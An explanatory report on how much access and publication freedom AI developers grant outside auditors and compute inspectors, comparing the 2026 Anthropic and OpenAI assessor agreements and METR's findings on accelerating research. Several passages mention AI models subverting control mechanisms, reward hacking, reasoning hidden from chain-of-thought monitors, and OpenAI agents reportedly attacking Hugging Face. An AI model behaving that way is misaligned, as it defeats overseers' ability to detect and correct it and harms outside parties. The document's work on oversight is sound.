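# Consent requirements for external audits and compute inspections of AI developers

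## What audits, compute inspections and consent are

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train advanced AI models on many thousands of specialised chips. They make claims about which dangers they tested for, which safeguards they added and how much computing power the training took. Outsiders can check these claims through audits, which examine a company's models, records and practices, and compute inspections, which examine the chips. Both require access to material in offices or data centres, and at present the owner usually has to consent before anyone else may see it. The owner can also refuse or set conditions, and those conditions affect what the outsiders can conclude.

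### Audits, evaluations and inspections

The field has no settled vocabulary, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable set of terms. Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much compute was used in training. Evaluation means measuring or describing a model or the organisation that runs it, for example by testing how well a model writes working attack code. Assessment covers both. An audit is more demanding because it requires a qualified party to examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims systematically, so that others can rely on its statements or on its compliance with a standard. An auditor of a leading AI company must also come from outside the company and see non-public information. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the assessor is the outsider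 who examines it, whether through a full audit or a single test.

People have confused evaluations with audits. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude to be audits. It described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest level of what they would call an audit.

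Small specialist organisations do much of this work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; Irregular, which tests cyber capabilities; and AVERI, which works on the practice of auditing. In government, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. A developer can also create an internal audit function that reports to its board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Such a team is meant to have unrestricted access, but outsiders have little reason to treat it as independent.

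A compute inspection establishes, on site or remotely, which AI chips exist, where they are and what their users do with them. "Compute" means computing power, which analysts usually count in arithmetic operations. Chips are convenient to inspect because training a leading model takes thousands of them for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI, which nobody can yet define well enough to ban directly. Its procedure is to exclude all computers too weak for a large run, then check that nobody is using the rest for one. The data-centre operator, who may or may not be the developer, is responsible for the building that houses the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), much of the equipment for such inspections does not exist yet or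 has had no serious testing. The inspector in that paper's scheme could be a government body or a third party.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can contain something false or leave something out. A developer that declares three training runs and proves the figure for each has shown that its declaration is correct, but not that there was no fourth run. Confirming that a declaration leaves out nothing material is what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

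Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job along the same line. For declared computing, the inspector has to confirm that the models and their outputs came about as stated, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the inspector has to confirm that the declared uses add up to everything the known data centres did, and that nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere. A careful cheat will attack whichever of these four checks is weakest. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore roughly the lowest of the four, not their average. If an inspector would expose a lie nine times in ten at three of the checks but find a hidden data centre only one time in five, the whole regime catches a careful cheat one time in five. (The rule breaks down somewhat when the cheat spreads small violations over several checks.)

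Better inspection tools alone cannot reveal everything a developer is doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chip-level devices that could certify how much compute and data a training run used, but they provide no information about data centres that lack them. Audits of models have the same weakness because a developer keeps many models at once, including internal research versions and custom builds for particular customers. An assessor can correctly conclude that the flagship product is under control while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.

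### Six points at which the host can refuse

The inspected party, or host, can say no at six successive moments: entry, choice of assessor, scope, interviews, publication and continuation.

If a company refuses entry, the assessor can test only its public product. Such testing has some value, but it reveals nothing about models the company uses only internally and little about how it trained them, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester and make the product behave better. A refusal of entry is at least visible. As Baker and colleagues note, inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation, and the drafters of an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Refusals later in the process are harder for the public to notice.

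When a developer turns down one assessor in favour of another, there is less reason to believe the result, even if the same documents are available, because an assessor who hopes for the next engagement has a motive to be mild. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies pick their auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries. Developers may also consent to or refuse parts of the scope, which is the set of models, records and buildings the assessor may examine. Refusing mostly makes the assessment less complete. It can exclude more than either side realised when they signed, because assessors often discover what matters only halfway through.

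Assessors need interviews to compare a developer's policies with its practice, because documents show who was supposed to approve a release, but staff know who actually did. A manager's presence can undermine that comparison almost as much as having no interviews, which is presumably why METR has asked developers to allow private ones.

A host that refuses publication keeps the findings from everyone but the assessor. A redaction right is milder and lets the developer remove information from a report before it is published. Disclosure of limits offsets this by giving the assessor the right to say publicly what the host refused or redacted and how that affected the conclusions. The host can also refuse continuation, which means ending the assessor's access. Past findings remain available, but even accurate ones can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly change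 their models and the surrounding software. If the assessor is checking a promise about future conduct, losing continued access removes nearly all the evidence.

Hosts have serious reasons to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft, tampering, stolen credentials and access that continues after the engagement ends. Developers also cannot waive some legal restrictions. Privacy law limits who may see some training data, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from certain technical information.

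### Whose agreement the assessor needs

An audit or inspection often needs the consent of parties other than the developer. A developer that rents its chips cannot let an inspector into the data center, because the operator controls the doors, the racks and the electricity meters. A cloud supplier knows which customers rented how many chips, and for how long. If a check relies on security functions inside the chip, the chip maker has to build those functions and the inspector has to trust the maker. The host government may keep foreign inspectors out. Under an international agreement, it may itself be the inspected party and bind the companies on its territory. Any one of these parties can block a check that the others have agreed to.

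### Favour, contract, duty, power

What a refusal costs the host depends on how the assessor came to be there.

Developers sometimes give an assessor access as a favour, which they can withdraw at any time with no consequence beyond some embarrassment. METR's early pilots took place under a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement restricts what the assessor can disclose but doesn't oblige the developer to continue providing access.

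A contract obliges the developer to give the access it promised, but the developer can still refuse anything the contract allows it to. Developers mostly negotiate these contracts one by one and keep the terms confidential, so outsiders rarely know what a developer may refuse.

A developer with a legal duty to be audited cannot lawfully go without an audit, but it may still be able to choose the auditor and argue about what the auditor sees. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the EU AI Act, commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that "sufficient" remains ambiguous.

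An inspector with the power to enter or demand access, normally a public authority, chooses the day, the building and the documents. A host that refuses faces a penalty. The inspection therefore does not require the host's consent, although cooperation still helps because someone has to explain the logs.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

An assessor's level of access to a model is separate from the legal basis for the assessment. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the assessor can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation, the ability to retrain the model on custom data, and a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the assessor full access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the architecture, the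 training data and the development records.

Company records and staff matter as much to an audit as the model does. Gomez and colleagues sort what an auditor may see into four kinds of information: structural, such as organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as incident records and staff interviews; and technical, such as logs and code. The complete weights of one model do not reveal whether the company trained another, but a purchase ledger or an engineer might.

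Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a sceptical reader can place in an audit's conclusions, given the auditor's access, time and methods.

| Level and duration | What the developer has to open | What can still escape the auditor | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
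| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; compute allocation records; decision and incident records; staff across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full compute accounting; authority to examine any system or decision and interview all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supply chains | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
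| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks, including destructive tests of sample chips; short-notice inspections; several independently selected audit teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

The authors say both 2027 dates are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which gives them a stake in the recommendation.

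The largest step for the developer is from AAL-2, where it opens samples to auditors, to AAL-3, where it can no longer put anything relevant out of bounds. Even the closest arrangement of 2026 did not reach AAL-3. Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff but kept model architecture off limits, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Consent is not the only obstacle, because even a developer willing to open everything could not get an AAL-4 audit today.

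### One claim under each arrangement

Suppose a developer states that none of its training runs exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The statement is true only if three conditions hold: every declared run stayed within the limit, the developer's known chips carried out no other run above it, and no run above it took place on undeclared chips. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

A developer voluntarily shows an assessor the logs of its largest declared run, which it puts at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The assessor can check that figure in two ways. The first is a common rule of thumb for language models, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. With 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion words or fragments, this gives 3 × 10²⁵. The second is an estimate from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each do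 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates agree, so the figure for this run is probably correct, but the assessor has learned nothing about any run the developer chose not to show.

A contract can add compute allocation records and interviews with engineers, and the assessor can then try to account for all the developer's computing. If the developer has 50,000 such chips running at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If training, experiments and service to customers account for 4.8 × 10²⁶, the remainder is 1.5 × 10²⁶, enough for a forbidden run. The remainder may be idle time, but to check this the assessor needs the operator's power readings, and an operator who did not sign the contract can decline to supply them. The estimate is also sensitive to the utilisation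 figure. At 50 per cent the yearly total rises to 7.9 × 10²⁶, so an error of ten percentage points alone exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation among the open research problems. Under a contract, the assessor can therefore test the first part of the claim well but the second part only roughly.

A legally required audit gives the auditor much the same evidence as one the developer agrees to, but legislators set the scope. They can require the developer to submit every run, including those on rented chips, and can penalize false declarations. If the statute binds only the developer, the auditor cannot inspect the data center operator's meters without the operator's consent, and has only the developer's signed statement that it used no undeclared chips.

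An inspector with the power to demand access can get sales, rental and electricity records from the operator, the cloud supplier and the chip seller, and compare them with the developer's declaration. This tests the second part of the claim much more thoroughly, within the limits of the utilisation estimate. It also begins to test the third part, because chips that were bought but are not in any declared building must be elsewhere. The power ends at the border, where the inspector needs another government's agreement. Even with a right to enter any building, inspectors depend on leads, such as those from whistleblowers and national intelligence, to know which one to enter.

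## What developers' agreements let outside assessors see and publish

In 2025, an assessor who tested an unreleased OpenAI model needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts. These treat the unreleased model, its outputs, anything the assessor discovers by using it, and the contract's own terms as confidential. An assessor who was denied approval would therefore have struggled to disclose even the approval requirement. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but the model would be long out of date by then. OpenAI said it wanted approval to protect confidential information and check facts.

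Little had changed by June 2026, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers cannot tell from such a note whether the developer used its veto.

Two other exercises that year gave the developer less control. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and reached its own conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted original and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. This gave the public an outside opinion on passages it could not read. Versions of both practices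 are now contract terms.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers for outside assessors. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is so far the only assessor in the third tier.

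OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The plans for METR and for Goodfire, a lab that studies what happens inside models, appear in OpenAI's own post. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that post at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Much of the access concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

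| Agreement | People and period | What the assessor can see, and whom it can question | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | Six METR employees | Internal systems and tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff see them; Anthropic encourages staff to share information. Closed: customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Its own assessments, without approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
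| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | A review of one chapter | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records that bear on four agreed claims; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports, after redaction; staff remarks only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish the finding independently |
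| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; some alignment evaluations; many transcripts; safety documentation | Results on released models only, after redaction; a board committee gets the full version |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments, one of them agreed only in preliminary form | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
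| OpenAI and Goodfire | Embedded researchers | Model internals, including during training runs | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

### Choosing the assessors

Both companies choose which organisations assess them. Anthropic has at least published its criteria. It wants assessors who know how tests of advanced models go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

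OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest. These are ordinary grounds for excluding someone, but they are broad enough that a company could use "confidentiality" to exclude the person most likely to write a harsh report. The public can't find out whether a more sceptical team would have reached the same verdict. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but the promise does not expressly cover people OpenAI rejected.

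Payment is a limited problem because some assessors accept none. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies do give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and desks. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI offered all its assessors compensation, and some declined. An unpaid assessor can still want to be asked back, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

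Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own staff as the primary audience. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it an outside check when the findings are mainly for the people being examined.

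### What the assessors can see

Anthropic withholds three kinds of information from METR, including customer data and legally privileged information. METR therefore has to rely on Anthropic's account of how Claude behaves when customers use it, and cannot tell whether the company's lawyers had warned of a risk that managers later call unforeseeable. These two exclusions are unsurprising, since customers never agreed to let METR read their files and companies rarely share legal advice.

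The third exclusion, architecture, is more contentious. A model's architecture is the parts it has and how information passes between them. Anthropic told staff to share information with METR except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as architecture, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The worry is reasonable because a rival who learns of a better design can use it without stealing the model.

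Some safety questions, however, depend on a model's architecture. Assessors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The Journal reported on three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn. They said they had raised concerns inside the company about new architectures that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. An assessor who doesn't know the architecture could read a model's entire chain of thought and still not know how much of its reasoning happened outside it.

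Press accounts differ on how far Anthropic's exclusion goes. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, which suggests that METR can see them. Reuters' longer report says METR cannot see the architecture, and the Journal's account of the instructions to staff also suggests this. The difference matters because an assessor who has seen a secret can take it into account without publishing it. On the stricter reading, which has more support, METR has to reach its conclusions without knowing the design.

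OpenAI's agreements restrict the question as well as the information. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. There are four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means working against the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control.
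2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

An assessor with a limited scope cannot fully verify the third claim, that something never happened, because as worded it isn't limited to particular models or a particular period. If Apollo examined two models over two months and found no attempt at subversion, it could vouch only for those models during those months, which is the completeness problem again.

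OpenAI can also withhold information within the agreed scope for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. I think Apollo would find that promise hard to enforce.

The same document can contain both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was a main cause of dispute between assessors and developers. When OpenAI withholds such a document, Apollo cannot tell whether the trade secret or the evidence of risk was the reason.

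Transluce is assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score for a task instead of doing the task). It will see only some of those tests, so it can judge the quality of only those. It can also run some of its own tests on the available models, so it doesn't have to take all of OpenAI's results on trust.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. It would set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It could not learn from that run whether smaller runs produced worse behaviour, or whether misbehaviour was increasing from one model to the next. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had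 proposed.

Staff messages are another gap in outside access at OpenAI. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Old messages can add to the formal record of a decision by showing what people knew when they made it. Without them, an assessor has trouble telling whether an explanation reflects what people thought at the time or was thought of afterwards.

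OpenAI says that it matches access to what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. A company spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. This approach is partly reasonable, because six people with four months cannot examine a whole company, and a team with a defined claim and the relevant records is more likely to finish. But readers would be misled if they took a finding about one training run as a finding about OpenAI as a whole.

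### Whom they can talk to

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement is weaker than a right to interview anyone in private, but it lets METR follow a lead from one person to the next.

OpenAI chooses the list of employees with whom Apollo can discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names and ask for additions. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unlisted engineer with bad news about a manager's project would therefore have to let the company know before telling Apollo. Von Arx objects that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and an assessor can hardly ask to interview the one person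 who knows about a problem the assessor has not heard of.

OpenAI says it recently fired three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside assessors. He told the Journal that the company's stated reason for firing him was a breach of trust, because he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". Whichever account is right, the firings give employees a reason to hesitate before contacting Apollo without permission.

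Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot disclose that the monitor was off.

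OpenAI presents attestation as a way for assessors to get official statements about things they have heard informally. This is useful because engineers misremember, and a false formal statement would embarrass a company far more than a wrong informal remark. But the rule also gives the company control over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its documents.

### What they can publish

An assessor in Anthropic's first tier is still in roughly the same position as OpenAI's assessors were in 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, though Anthropic said it would consider broader rights afterwards. If such a review never appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the assessor had nothing to report or the developer refused approval.

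METR's position is much stronger because Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR writes about risks, incidents and practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic's reason for not publishing everything itself is that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR is supposed to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Readers often won't be able to check those conclusions and will have to trust METR, which is considerably better than having to trust Anthropic.

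Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. A report could therefore state that training had encouraged subversion but omit the example that persuaded Apollo. Other researchers would then know the conclusion but could not judge how well the evidence supported it.

Transluce accepted the strictest publication limit of the four. It will test at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. The public will therefore not learn from Transluce whether the models OpenAI now uses internally behave worse than those it sells. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release.

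Transluce's announcement gives no reason for the ban. The 2025 contracts suggest one, since they treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential until OpenAI released the model. Transluce does not mention a similar date after which it can publish its findings. OpenAI does not appear to consider all findings about internal use too sensitive to publish, because Apollo's second report is due to cover internal deployment.

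The full version of Transluce's findings goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors who learn of a dangerous internal model can act on it, which may do more immediate good than a public report. But outsiders will not know what the committee read or whether it acted.

### The right to say what is missing

The biggest change since 2025 is that assessors may now describe the restrictions placed on them. METR can explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. Apollo can publish the conditions of its work, the questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the result.

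This right discourages petty refusals, because a developer that refuses a harmless request can expect assessors to report it publicly. It also spares assessors from choosing between resigning and signing a report they consider misleading. In OpenAI's earlier trial with staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, METR said publicly that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, so readers at least knew that the published account was incomplete.

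Disclosing what was withheld works better for redactions than for limits on scope. Assessors who have read a passage before it is redacted know what was removed and can say how much it mattered, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. If they asked for records but never saw them, they can report only the request, and if they didn't know the records existed, they have nothing to report. The right to disclose is therefore most useful to METR at Anthropic, where the assessors can look around, and less useful to a team that has to guess what to request.

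### When the two sides disagree

Transluce describes a procedure for disputes with OpenAI about access, redactions and other conditions. Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management but is still part of OpenAI, and the procedure includes no outside arbitrator. A six-week assessment also leaves little time for appeals.

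Apollo's disagreement with OpenAI became public within weeks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), citing a TechCrunch report from early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI took the full scope of the assessment to mean one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

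The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The largest reinforcement learning run contains a great deal of material but is only one stage in the training of one model. The disagreement seems to be about what OpenAI had promised. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet say where the limit on access lies. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result under the agreement, but it would take a lot of work to learn only that the scope was too small.

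Chen also expressed disappointment at an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Apollo has a contractual right to explain its limits, but Chen's complaint shows that using this right in the middle of the work may damage its relations with the people who decide on its next request.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but the legal position is quite different because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank cannot make its regulator leave.

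### How the terms compare with what assessors asked for

On 29 September Apollo said that meaningful outside testing requires embedded assessors with access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the controls around the model. Seven weeks later Apollo announced a pilot agreement with a list of approved contacts and limited claims. The pilot falls short of Apollo's own standard, and Apollo called it an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

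In mid-October, METR published proposals calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms come close to this, except on architecture. OpenAI's do not; Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that level of access in September.

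METR also proposes that developers let outside assessors examine internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour. The assessors would also examine whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR's two planned assessments at OpenAI address incidents and undetected harm by agents, within narrow limits. Neither covers the speed of research, which an outsider would find very hard to estimate from public products.

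Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for assessors, but it does not claim that those conditions meet the standard. A common format should make it easier to compare agreements, which now requires piecing together blog posts, social media threads and news reports.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the same White House accord as Anthropic and OpenAI, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not specify who chooses the assessor, what the assessor sees or who approves the report, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ greatly on these terms.

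METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models, but the evaluations on its public list that were done in partnership with a developer cover only OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other evaluations on the list cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement.

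## What three consented investigations could and could not establish

By early November 2026, METR had published results from three investigations that developers had invited before the new agreements took effect. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. At OpenAI, it worked with Redwood Research on two shorter projects: a pilot of embedded access and an inquiry into the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In all three investigations, the developer could remove material from the report before publication.

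| | Acceleration at Anthropic | Hugging Face attack | Pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 August to 29 October | Six days over three visits, instead of the planned two days | 21 July to 11 August |
| Assessors | METR staff | Researchers from METR and Redwood | One researcher from each organisation |
| Access | Internal test scores, compute and staffing data, about 15 interviews | Transcripts of the agents' work, with a fuller set on the last visit | Code, documentation and some technical staff |
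| Redaction terms | Anthropic could remove anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had done so | OpenAI redacted non-public information and commented on the draft | OpenAI could redact the public summary; the assessors could not independently disclose redactions |
| Result | Capabilities improving about twice as fast as before | An account of what the agents did and why | A 61-page private report |
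| What readers could not check | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Whether the transcripts were complete, and how far tact shaped the text | Almost everything behind the summary |

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning.

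According to METR's list, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The two sides had set a wide scope for the interviews in advance, excluding particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR probably needed their help to understand the material, but this meant relying on employees of the company it was assessing.

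The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The technical explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which uses item response theory from exam design. In the theory's usual form, a model of capability C is expected to score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. Analysts choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so no model has to take every test. They then plot capability against time, fit one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

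With the break in October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If it had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the METR report quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

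METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval covers noise in the scores but not the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low, including that further automation of research could already be adding to the speed.

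Outsiders could not have calculated this figure, because Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are also not directly comparable with public ones. Public data do show an earlier acceleration across the whole field. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that the best score from any developer began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

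The evidence for a later change at Anthropic came partly from models that the public could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These internal models make it very hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued this.

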